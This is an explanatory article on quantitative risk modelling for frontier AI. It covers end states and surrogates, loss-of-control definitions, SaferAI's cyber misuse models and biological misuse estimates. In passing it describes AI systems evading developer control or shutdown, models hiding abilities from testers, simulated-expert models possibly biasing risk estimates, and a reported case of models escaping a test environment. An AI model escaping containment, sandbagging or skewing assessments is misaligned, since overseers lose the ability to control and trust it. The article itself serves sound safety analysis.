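SB 53 also requires the harm to arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. Fifty separate frauds of $30 million each would not qualify, although they would total $1.5 billion.

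Deaths and financial losses are easier to define than most things in AI safety, but they are difficult to attribute to a model. If a group that used a chatbot releases a pathogen, investigators have to establish whether the chatbot made a material difference. The harm also occurs outside the developer's system, so estimating its frequency requires a model of attackers, targets and emergency services. Final harm is the right end state for a study of society as a whole, but it can't serve as a surrogate because it is what a surrogate is supposed to stand in for. A developer that wants a number it can check against its own records needs a different end state.

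These texts supply something like a definition of core damage, but none of them sets an acceptable frequency for it. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", which leaves open whether a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year is material.

### Expected damage and the chance of a large loss

A single threshold treats 51 deaths and 5 million deaths as the same end state. Analysts can account for the size of the harm by estimating expected annual damage, as several published cyber models do, or the chance that losses will exceed a given amount. Jackson and colleagues describe the probability of exceeding a harm threshold within a set period as a result that decision-makers can use. One proposal they review would use such a probability to trigger a response, such as a mandatory audit or a pause in deployment.

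Banks have used measures of this kind for decades. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two. Value-at-risk is the loss a bank does not expect to exceed over a given period, at a chosen level of confidence. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss when losses exceed that amount.

These measures can rank the same two risks in opposite orders. Suppose one AI system causes $100 million of minor fraud every year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster and otherwise does no damage:

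| Measure for one year | Steady fraud | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | $100 million | $100 million |
| Value-at-risk at 95 percent | $100 million | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Chance of losing more than $1 billion | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

The two systems have the same expected damage. Value-at-risk makes the second look harmless, because the disaster lies beyond the 95 percent level. For catastrophic risk, an analyst should report at least one of the last two measures. Both depend heavily on the estimated size and frequency of events that have never happened, for which the data are weakest.

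Financial losses also leave out harms such as deaths. To add deaths to financial losses, the analyst has to put a price on a life, and readers who disagree with that price can't recover the original estimates from the total. It is safer to report deaths and financial losses separately.

Both kinds of measure share the drawbacks of final harm as an end state. The losses occur outside the developer's organisation, and the analyst has to model society to estimate them.

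### Intermediate states

The closest counterparts to core damage are intermediate states that can lead to harm. Three plausible candidates appear below, alongside the end states discussed above and the capability thresholds that many developers already use.

| Candidate | Clear definition? | Inside the developer's system? | Precedes nearly all severe harm? | Possible to estimate without modelling society? |
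|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final harm above a threshold | Yes, apart from attribution | No | It is the harm | No |
| Expected damage, or chance of a large loss | Yes, once the loss and period are fixed | No | It measures the harm | No |
| Dangerous help reaches a capable attacker | Only with a written standard | The help is, the attacker is not | For misuse of that model, mostly | Partly |
| Someone steals the weights | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly, apart from the number of attempts |
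| A model acts outside its developer's control | Depends on the wording | At first | For loss of control, but not for misuse | Partly |
| A model crosses a capability threshold | Yes, with a fixed test | Yes | Yes, as a precondition | Yes |

"Dangerous help" needs a definition that two reviewers would apply in the same way. One possible definition is a correct answer to any question on a confidential list of critical steps in making a weapon. The developer can audit conversations against such a list, but will find it much harder to learn whether the person asking has a laboratory. An attacker can also assemble useful help from answers that each look harmless.

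Theft of the weights is easier to define. An analyst can say it has occurred once a complete, usable copy exists on a computer that the developer neither controls nor has authorised. But theft precedes only a small part of the possible harms, because an attacker who can get help from the developer's public service does not need to steal the weights. Data on thefts will also remain scarce. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the reports it requires will not cover all thefts.

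An end state defined as a model acting outside its developer's control has a similar limitation. It could precede most harm from a model that pursues its own goals, but it is irrelevant to harm from a terrorist who uses an obedient model.

No intermediate state covers both misuse and loss of control the way core damage covers both a pipe break and a power failure. In a reactor, accident sequences that begin very differently can all damage the same fuel. An AI model's capabilities can affect the world through an ordinary conversation, a stolen copy or an agent with too many permissions, and no single barrier protects against all of them.

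An analyst could report several categories of end state instead of one, as the nuclear field did for new reactor types. A developer might publish separate frequencies for delivering dangerous help, losing model weights and losing control of agents. It should not add these frequencies together, because the same incident can fall into two categories and the harm that follows may differ greatly between them.

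### When the surrogate ranks two risks wrongly

The frequency of even a single well-defined end state can be a misleading measure of risk, because the chance that severe harm follows can differ between products. Suppose a developer sells the same AI model in two products, an assistant for biology laboratories and a homework service for schools. For each product, the analyst expects dangerous help to reach someone with harmful intentions 0.1 times a year. Severe harm follows 1 time in 10 for the laboratory assistant, because many of its users have the equipment and training to act on the help, but only 1 time in 10,000 for the homework service.

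| Product | Help delivered per year | Chance that severe harm follows | Severe harm per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assistant | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Homework service | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |

The products score the same on the surrogate, but their risks differ a thousandfold. A developer that relied on it could easily spend its safety budget on the wrong product. Halving the rate for the laboratory assistant would prevent 500 times as much severe harm as shutting down the homework service.

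The developer could set a limit that assumes the worse figure, 1 in 10, for both products. That would protect the public, but it would overstate the risk of the homework service a thousandfold. Applying the rules for large reactors to a microreactor overstates its risk in much the same way.

A better remedy is to move the surrogate closer to the harm. Suppose the analyst redefines the state as dangerous help reaching someone with harmful intentions and access to a laboratory. All of the laboratory assistant's cases qualify, but only 1 in 1,000 of the homework service's cases do. The frequencies are now 0.1 per year for the laboratory assistant and 0.0001 for the homework service. If the redefined state leads to severe harm 1 time in 10 for both products, the surrogate ranks them correctly. But the analyst now has to find out who the users are, which is part of the information about the outside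 world that a surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Nuclear analysts face the same problem on a smaller scale, so they track large early releases as well as core damage. They can at least study the containment building that stands between the two states. For AI, the factors that affect whether dangerous help leads to a mass-casualty attack include the attacker's competence, police work and luck. A developer that reports an intermediate state should therefore also publish its estimate of how often severe harm follows, with a range, even one spanning several powers of ten.

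### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds based mostly on what a model can do. OpenAI's framework, for example, rates a model's biological and chemical capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer strengthens safeguards, tightens security or pauses deployment.

A capability threshold does well on the four properties, but so does the presence of fuel in a reactor, which nobody would use to measure how often accidents happen. A fixed test can define the threshold, the developer controls the model, dangerous capability comes before any harm that depends on it, and the test requires no model of the public. Similarly, fuel has a physical definition, is inside the plant, comes before every release, and can be verified without forecasting the weather.

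A capability threshold measures the hazard, not an end state, because the model keeps the capability whether safeguards succeed or fail. Touzet and colleagues therefore call capability scores an input to a risk model rather than its output.

The measure is still useful, particularly when the result is low. A 5-megawatt reactor can't release material that it doesn't contain, and a model that can't help with any step of making a weapon adds nothing to the risk of one being made. If testers could be sure that a model couldn't help, the developer wouldn't need to estimate how often its filters fail. Capability tests, unlike incident counts, also give results before release, when the developer can still change its plans.

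A high result is harder to interpret, because two models above the same threshold can face different numbers of attackers and have safeguards of different strength. Jackson and colleagues object that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. A developer could answer this objection by fixing the test and the pass mark in advance. This would give it a precise measure of hazard, but it would still have to estimate the risk, which also depends on the attackers and safeguards.

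### Whether loss of control is itself the harm

How to treat loss of control is a question of values as well as engineering. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, contrast two views. The more common view is that loss of control is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. The other, which they credit to Gomez, is that losing control over an AI is itself a psychological harm, which people should prevent whatever happens next.

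On the first view, loss of control is an intermediate state in the risk model, and the analyst must also estimate how often it leads to deaths or damage. On the second, it is an end state, so the analyst only has to estimate how often it occurs. Suppose a developer estimates that loss of control happens once in 50 years and leads to mass casualties 1 time in 100. The headline figure is then 1 in 5,000 per year on the first view and 1 in 50 per year on the second.

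The definition of loss of control also matters, and Barrett and colleagues quote two. The EU's Code of Practice refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, AI systems must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If an agent ignored shutdown commands for an hour until engineers cut its power, the event might meet the Code's definition, but it would not meet the report's. The report's definition also describes a state much closer to final harm, because people would have lost the means to prevent whatever came next.

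Analysts can avoid some of this argument by splitting loss of control into two states. Temporary loss of control, with a stated duration, would be an intermediate state, and it happens often enough to yield data, at least in tests. Lasting loss of control would be an end state, and analysts would report its frequency separately from deaths and financial damage. Readers who regard it as a harm in itself can use that frequency directly, and those who care only about its consequences can multiply it by an estimate of the harm that follows.

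### Harms without a moment of failure

An end state also requires the sequence to end. Barrett and colleagues distinguish decisive loss of control, an open and rapid takeover, from accumulative loss of control, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until something triggers the loss. Passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, may have no trigger. If a government gradually hands its benefit decisions to AI systems and loses the staff who could check them, nobody will be able to identify the day it lost control.

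Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as would one for the displacement of human labour. The frequency of crossing it would mean little, because a country might cross it only once. A forecast of the chance of a crossing within ten years would be more informative.

Nuclear regulation handles its own gradual harms outside the event tree. White describes a limit of 0.1 rem a year on the radiation dose that a plant's routine operation may give a member of the public, and a separate limit of 25 rem on the dose from a credible accident. (Acute radiation deaths begin at around 500 rem.) Inspectors can measure routine releases and order corrections while the plant runs, so nobody has to estimate how often a sequence of failures will breach the annual limit.

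Slow harms from AI could have limits of this kind too. A regulator might require an agency to keep enough trained staff to run its service without AI for a week, and test this every year. The comparison with routine radiation is imperfect, because a plant that exceeds its dose limit remains as easy to correct as before, while an institution that depends more on AI each year may become harder to correct. The limit would therefore have to be well short of the point at which people could no longer go back to working without AI.

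### Forbidding some end states outright

Setting an acceptable frequency above zero for the worst outcomes is hard to defend in public. Touzet and colleagues argue that some risks involve harm so severe that their probability "must be zero", and that developers should have to provide deterministic proof of safety for these risks. Under their proposal, developers would estimate likelihood and severity for all other risks. In one arrangement the paper describes, regulators would compare those estimates with preset limits and decide whether the developer may deploy the system.

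A deterministic analysis asks whether a system survives a specified challenge, regardless of how likely the challenge is. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that each combines such requirements with probabilistic estimates:

| Industry | Deterministic part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand specified accidents, such as the break of a major coolant pipe, under pessimistic assumptions | Risk assessment covering thousands of sequences |
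| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Ratings of the likelihood and severity of hazards |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, which largely ignore how likely an attack is | Simulated financial losses, as in FAIR |
| Finance | Stress tests against fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession | Value-at-risk and related measures |
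| Submarines | The US Navy demands verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Selective use for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The comparison supports a mixture of methods, but not a claim that an end state has zero probability. These industries require a system to survive particular challenges, which doesn't prove that an end state can never occur. An aircraft that can climb after losing one engine may still crash after losing two. The nuclear requirement covers a list of accidents that designers consider credible, and White quotes the NRC's legal standard as "reasonable assurance of adequate protection – not the elimination of all risk". Even the submarine programme, the strictest of the five, aims for "maximum reasonable assurance". In cybersecurity, the deterministic part is a scoring system that guarantees nothing.

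Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that such proof is not yet possible for frontier AI. It is difficult to list every credible accident, models can find ways around rules that looked sound, and testers can't stage a catastrophic loss of control to see whether the safeguards hold. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe. They add that the need for fixed guarantees will probably become acute at about the time risk estimates become less reliable, because models may by then be hiding their abilities from testers.

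Treaties are a different precedent for absolute limits. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of intolerable AI risk partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Those bans prohibit conduct, such as making or using a weapon, so a state can decide to comply. A developer can also decide to comply with a rule against giving an AI agent access to nuclear launch systems, but not with a rule against human extinction, because no decision of its own guarantees that extinction won't happen.

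The dual approach is more workable if regulators ban actions and configurations and use probability estimates for end states. For instance, they could ban testing certain models on any computer physically connected to the internet, and inspectors could check compliance by examining the cables. The ban would almost certainly close one route to an intolerable outcome, but analysts would still have to estimate the risk from the other routes. If a law instead required the outcome to have zero probability, the regulator would have to reject every model capable of causing it or accept an argument that falls short of proof.

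## Misuse scenarios modelled as event sequences

To estimate how often misuse leads to serious harm, an analyst needs a scenario, a list of its steps and a number for each step. SaferAI has published the most detailed attempt at this so far. In December 2025 it released its general method, including the procedure that narrows 560 kinds of cyberattack to a few. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) uses this method to build nine models of AI-assisted attacks.

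### SaferAI's risk equation

Murray and colleagues calculate the expected harm from one scenario as a product:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × P(success) × damage per success

The product of the first two factors is what FAIR calls threat event frequency. SaferAI keeps them separate because AI could draw in new attackers, let existing ones work faster, or both. P(success) is the product of the probabilities of succeeding at each stage of the attack, given that the earlier stages succeeded. The cyber models take their stages from the 14 "tactics" in MITRE ATT&CK, such as Initial Access and Lateral Movement (spreading from one part of a network to others).

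Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack 20 small companies a year. An attack has three stages, which succeed 50, 40 and 50 percent of the time, so 10 percent of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $300,000. The expected harm is $30 million a year. Now suppose AI brings in 10 more groups, raises attempts to 25 per group, and raises the stage probabilities to 60, 50 and 60 percent. The expected harm becomes $81 million. It has grown 2.7 times, although no single input rose by more than a quarter. (These figures are invented, like those in later examples that name no source.)

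Each sequence starts with an attempted attack, which would be called a hazard event in nuclear risk analysis because no defence has failed yet. The branches are the stages of the attack, and an attacker who gets through a stage has defeated one of the target's defences. The end state is a financial loss. The system boundary includes attackers and their victims but excludes the AI model, whose level of capability is taken as given.

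The nine cyber models therefore leave out the developer's filters and monitoring. The researchers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, because jailbreaks still work and anyone can modify an open-weight model. They suggest that later versions multiply by the probability that an attacker gets such access. That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, since attackers who are denied access can still attack without AI. If filters kept AI from 9 in 10 attackers in the example, the expected harm would be 0.9 × $30 million + 0.1 × $81 million, or about $35 million.

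### How to split an attack into steps

A narrow step is easier to estimate than a broad one, and an analyst can more easily match it to a test of what AI can do. But each split also commits the risk model to particular ways of attacking. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network can allow for methods that nobody has listed, whereas a model that spells out the methods will miss some. Murray and colleagues keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step, and they avoid:

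- steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path
- steps that help the attacker but are not necessary
- steps that fail for the same reason as an earlier step, which would count one failure twice
- splits where data exist for the overall result but not for the parts

Failure at reconnaissance, the stage in which attackers gather information about a target, can be counted twice. An attacker who fails at it may never launch the attack, so the failure already lowers the number of attempts. Some of the cyber models therefore set the probability of success at this stage to 100 percent.

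Some stages contain several methods, which the researchers combine in one of three ways. Suppose one method works 30 percent of the time and another 40 percent. If the attacker needs both, the stage succeeds 12 percent of the time. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it succeeds 58 percent of the time. If the attacker has to choose one, for example because a failed attempt would expose the attack, it succeeds 30 or 40 percent of the time, depending on the method chosen.

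In these models, each stage can only succeed or fail, but real attacks can partly succeed. A security expert who reviewed one of the ransomware models commented that criminals who get about 60 percent of the data they wanted often have enough for extortion. Attackers may also need to repeat a stage, such as Lateral Movement, several times in one attack, and the experts have to give a single probability that covers all the repetitions.

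### The baseline, and why it is disappearing

The baseline is the value of each factor when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. SaferAI estimates it from incident reports, case studies and industry statistics, most of which date from before attackers widely adopted AI. A specialist reviews each risk model.

The public data are poor. Attackers don't report their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic. Several estimates in the model of ransomware attacks on small companies are marked "source material is weak".

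To find out whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasoning to match, and sent the scenario to one of their cybersecurity reviewers. He objected to all three:

| Stage | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 50% | 85% | A little high, perhaps 60% |
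| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collection | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to hold attackers back much |

The result is encouraging, but the researchers had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain falsified values, and they published his comments only on the three altered steps. A reviewer who objected to everything would also have caught all three, so readers need his reactions to the other nine steps to judge the result. The check also tests only whether his beliefs were closer to the original estimates than to the false ones. His beliefs and the original estimates could both be wrong, particularly if he and the researchers had read the same weak sources.

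A more lasting problem, which Jackson and colleagues warn of in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, is that data on attacks carried out without frontier AI will become harder to find as attackers build AI into their work in ways that outsiders can't see. That change is well under way in cybercrime. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, cite an Anthropic investigation from November 2025 into an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations.

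Uplift is easy to understate when the baseline already includes the effects of AI. Suppose a type of attack would cause $100 million of damage a year without AI, $150 million with the AI of 2025 and $225 million with the AI of 2027. An analyst who takes 2025 as the baseline will attribute $75 million to AI instead of $125 million. Using 2022 figures doesn't solve the problem, because defences, policing and victims' willingness to pay ransoms have also changed since then.

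Some decisions do not require the baseline. A regulator that limits total expected harm needs only the total. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release would add, which requires an estimate of the harm expected without it.

### From benchmark scores to branch probabilities

After setting the baseline, SaferAI estimates how each factor changes as AI improves. It uses benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for AI models, because they are cheap to run on every new model. It chose two from more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them.

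The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and pick five from each benchmark. For each factor, experts then answer one question about each of the five tasks: if this is the hardest task that the AI can reliably solve (more than nine times in ten), how likely is this attacker to get through this stage against this target? The answers form a curve relating benchmark score to probability, so anyone with a new model's score can read off an estimate without interviewing experts again.

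The experts follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first privately gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their disagreements in a workshop and make a second set of estimates, without having to agree. Finally, the researchers combine the second set.

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered a single scenario, in which a criminal group uses ransomware against small companies. Ten factors with five tasks each would have required 50 estimates from each expert per round, so the researchers left out any probability whose baseline was at least 85 percent. One scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project on LessWrong.

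Even careful experts found the task hard. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

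The weakest step is estimating the probability of a branch of the attack from a benchmark. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), yet one of the nine scenarios is a phishing attack. Experts told SaferAI that some tasks had little to do with the stage they were estimating. A probability based on such a task reflects the expert's general opinion about AI. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks most useful as signs that a capability exists, and poor measures of how likely or how harmful its use would be.

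In the discussion under SaferAI's summary, one commenter doubted that the steps were worth estimating at all. He would show experts everything known about a new AI model and ask them directly to estimate the annual damage. The experts could then consider that profitable attacks attract more attackers, or that heavy losses lead companies to spend more on defence, both of which the equation leaves out. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It conceded that recombining the narrow answers could lose any accuracy gained.

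The commenter is probably right about the total, at least for now, because leaving out feedback between attackers and defenders can matter more than improving the estimate of one stage. But a defender can't use a direct estimate of the total to decide which stage to strengthen. SaferAI hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find out where the detailed ones are unrealistic.

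### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI had too few human experts for the other eight scenarios, so it used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in their place. The researchers wrote profiles of five imaginary specialists, such as the head of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them. For each estimate, they gave the model a description of the attacker, the target, the stage and the benchmark task. They then told it to work out what the task implies about an AI's abilities, set a plausible range, and criticise its own first answer. A human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

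The ransomware scenario has estimates from both human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6 percent on average and never by more than 15 percent. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts'. These gaps multiply together, so the human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk, in places more than ten times as large.

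Other differences suggest that the simulated panel was less informative than its size implies. The five profiles' answers agreed with one another more than the humans' did, which may only be because one model produced them all. The simulated answers also sometimes put the risk lower for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the question assumed that such an AI could solve all the easier ones too.

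Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern they call epistemic circularity, in which the tool that estimates the danger has the same architecture as the systems under assessment. More capable models may detect that they are helping to assess AI risk, which could bias their answers. Assessors could limit the problem by using simulated experts only for factors on which they have matched humans, and by repeating the comparison with each new model. By that standard, the current results support using them to estimate stage probabilities, but not the number of attackers or the damage.

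### Combining the estimates

SaferAI combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, the same kind of random sampling that analysts use with FAIR:

1. Fit a curve to each expert's range and best guess for each factor.
2. Pick one expert at random.
3. Draw a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiply them.
4. Repeat many times and collect the results.

Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, so answers based on the same view of the world stay together. For example, an expert who expects AI to be very useful to criminals will probably give high values throughout.

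The curves matter because the average of a lopsided range can be far from the most likely value. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the researchers use a curve whose average is (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. If the damage from an attack is most likely $100,000 but could be anything from $50,000 to $900,000, the average is $225,000. Multiplying the most likely values together would therefore understate the expected harm.

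The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual harm, not how much the harm will vary from year to year. For example, being 90 percent sure that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion is different from predicting a 90 percent chance of more than $1 billion in damage this year. A rare, enormous attack could account for most of the true average, and experts are bad at allowing for such events when they estimate a mean. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably understates risk in those cases and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

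### What the nine cyber models found

The cyber study compares the baseline with two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level represents the best AI of late 2025, and the "saturated" level represents an AI that reliably solves the hardest tasks SaferAI selected from both benchmarks. OC1 to OC5 are the five levels of attacker on RAND's scale.

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Expected harm with late-2025 AI |
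|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Businesses with money or valuable data | Phishing | Rises most |
| OC2 | Same | Data theft and extortion | Rises |
| OC2 | Same | Theft and sale of login details | Rises |
| OC3 | Same | Denial of service | Rises |
| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware | Rises |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware | Falls |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Rises |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Rises |
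| OC5 | Government and defence | Espionage | Falls |

At the saturated level, the estimated risk is significantly higher still. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider comparisons between scenarios and factors more useful.

The two falls in these rows are partly an artefact of the ranges the simulated experts gave, so they don't show that AI makes espionage less harmful. The simulated experts did reason that the AI tools of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average even when the best guess goes up. The attack above has a most likely damage of $100,000 and an average of $225,000. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $120,000 but gives a range of only $80,000 to $200,000, the average drops to about $127,000.

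The researchers use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly, to work out how much each of the four factors contributes to the changes. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If the number of attackers doubled, the probability of success tripled and nothing else changed, risk would rise sixfold, with 39 percent of the rise attributed to the number of attackers and 61 percent to the probability of success.

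No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest factor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of attracting the police and to attackers' limited infrastructure. Among the attack stages, Execution, Impact, Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation had the most influence, though their influence varied between scenarios. Initial Access, for example, was among the most important stages in many scenarios but had a negative effect in a few.

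The human estimates for ransomware against small companies also suggest that the main obstacles change as AI improves. Without AI, attackers were more likely to fail at Privilege Escalation than at Lateral Movement, but with the AI of late 2025 the order reversed. AI could increase the number of successful attacks most at the stages where attackers now fail most often. Raising a stage's success rate from 25 to 100 percent would quadruple that number, while raising it from 90 to 100 percent would add only a ninth. Defenders who plan several years ahead should therefore ask whether AI could soon help attackers at the stages where they fail most.

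SaferAI also paired scenarios with small and large targets to explore whether AI helps attackers move on to bigger victims. The ransomware models gave no clear sign of this, because the number of groups attacking small companies grew while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The evidence from the infrastructure scenarios was mixed.

Uncertainty grew with capability in almost every scenario. In the human estimates, the average rise in risk was above the 75th percentile of the results because a minority of very high values pulled it up. All four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so better data on just one would not narrow the total much.

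The "state of the art" results are out of date because they represent Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55 percent of Cybench, and a 2025 version of OpenAI's Codex, which solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The two companies' strongest public models in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are several generations newer. In the scenario on large infrastructure, the simulated experts kept their estimates low because they judged that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits. Since then, OpenAI models have used a previously unknown flaw to escape a test environment and break into Hugging Face. The saturated level is probably the better guide to the present, but saturated benchmarks can't be used to measure how much further the risk has risen.

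SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents. Data for this are scarce, and Jackson and colleagues note that vulnerability databases typically don't record whether AI played a part. Some predictions are still specific enough to test. One model implies that once AI saturates BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that combine encryption with data theft. Murray and colleagues think the increase would be large enough for threat-intelligence firms to notice. The calculations hold defences constant, so if the increase doesn't appear, either the model is wrong or defences have improved.

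### A network that ends in a threshold

Each SaferAI model traces one kind of attack through to a loss in dollars. Jackson and colleagues instead ask whether AI has pushed a cyber risk past a level that society should not tolerate. They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity influences another. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks for its attack chains, but Jackson and colleagues would use one for conditions that act together, such as how autonomous an AI model is, how easily attackers can scale up, and which defences are in place. The last node represents the threshold, with states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable".

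The main attraction of the network is that new evidence about any part of it updates the probabilities of everything connected to that part. For example, a new model might have a 30 percent chance of being highly autonomous. If the probability of intolerable risk is 20 percent for a highly autonomous model and 2 percent otherwise, the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 7 percent. If the model then passes an autonomy test that 90 percent of highly autonomous models and 10 percent of others pass, the chance that it is highly autonomous rises to 79 percent. The probability of intolerable risk rises to about 16 percent.

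The network can also combine expert opinion with data by treating an expert's confidence as a number of imaginary observations. If an expert estimates that 20 percent of phishing campaigns succeed, with confidence worth 10 observations, the estimate counts as 2 successes in 10. If researchers then observe 5 successes in 10 real campaigns, the combined estimate is 7 in 20, or 35 percent. The expert's opinion counts for less as real cases accumulate, which is useful because data are scarce now but may improve.

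This network has no initiating event. It estimates the probability that a condition holds, not how often something happens, so it can't estimate annual loss without an attack frequency. It suits a regulator deciding whether to order an audit or a pause, while SaferAI's equation suits a company deciding how much to spend on defence.

Larger networks quickly become hard to fill in, because a node with five yes-or-no influences needs a probability for each of 32 combinations, and a node with ten needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. The inputs can be biased too. Jackson and colleagues, whose case study is phishing, point out that security companies may exaggerate such threats in their reports to increase demand for their products.

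The result is as hard to check as SaferAI's, because no dataset of intolerable AI risks exists. Jackson and colleagues suggest several partial tests, such as checking whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted the 2025 espionage campaign. They also accept that society, not statisticians, should decide when risk becomes intolerable.

### Biological misuse

Published estimates for biology put similar parts in a different order. Righetti's 2025 paper on AI and bioterrorism, as Murray and colleagues summarise it, starts from a hypothetical test result in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The paper then estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become. The test result describes what people can do with AI's help, which is closer to the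 harm than a benchmark score. Halstead and Righetti make a related estimate for computer worms.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) focuses on the developer's own defences. Testers try to get past an AI assistant's safeguards and estimate how much effort it takes. A mathematical model is then used to calculate how much misuse that effort would deter, and the final step is to assess the remaining risk.

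| Work | Boundary | What starts the sequence | Where safeguards enter | What it counts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Attackers and targets | An attempted attack | At each stage, as the target's defences | Expected financial loss per year |
| Jackson and colleagues | AI capabilities, attackers and defences | No single event | As nodes in the network | Probability that a threshold is crossed |
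| Righetti | Possible attackers and the public | A lone attacker's attempt | Before the attempt, by limiting who gains the ability | Change in the probability of an epidemic |
| Clymer and colleagues | An AI assistant and the people who try to misuse it | An attempt to misuse the assistant | At the start, as extra effort for the attacker | Remaining risk from the assistant |

Of the four, the safety case is the most useful to a developer that wants to know whether its filters are good enough, because it includes the filters' strength as a direct input. But Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in a safety case's conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim supporting it. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and each is 99 percent certain, its conclusion is only about 90 percent certain.

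There are even fewer incidents of biological misuse to learn from than of cybercrime, but the absence of a certain kind of attack is still some evidence about its rate. If none had occurred in 30 years, we could be 95 percent confident that the rate over that period was below about one every 10 years. That limit is far too high to be reassuring for an event that could kill millions of people, and it applies to a period when attackers had little or no help from AI.

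Experiments can provide better evidence, at least for single branches. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial tested one question in the sequence, whether untrained people can do the practical work, far more directly than a benchmark could. An analyst should therefore lower the estimated uplift on that branch for the AI of mid-2025.

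The analyst should not set the gain from AI to zero, because a trial of this size can miss a small gain, which would matter if many people might try. The result also doesn't cover attackers with laboratory training or the much stronger models released since. Still, a trial with a control group supplies its own baseline, while historical data on attackers will become less and less useful as one. Repeating the trial with each generation of models would show whether the probability at this branch is changing, as long as researchers can still find novices willing to work without AI.

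## Loss-of-control scenarios modelled as trees and control structures

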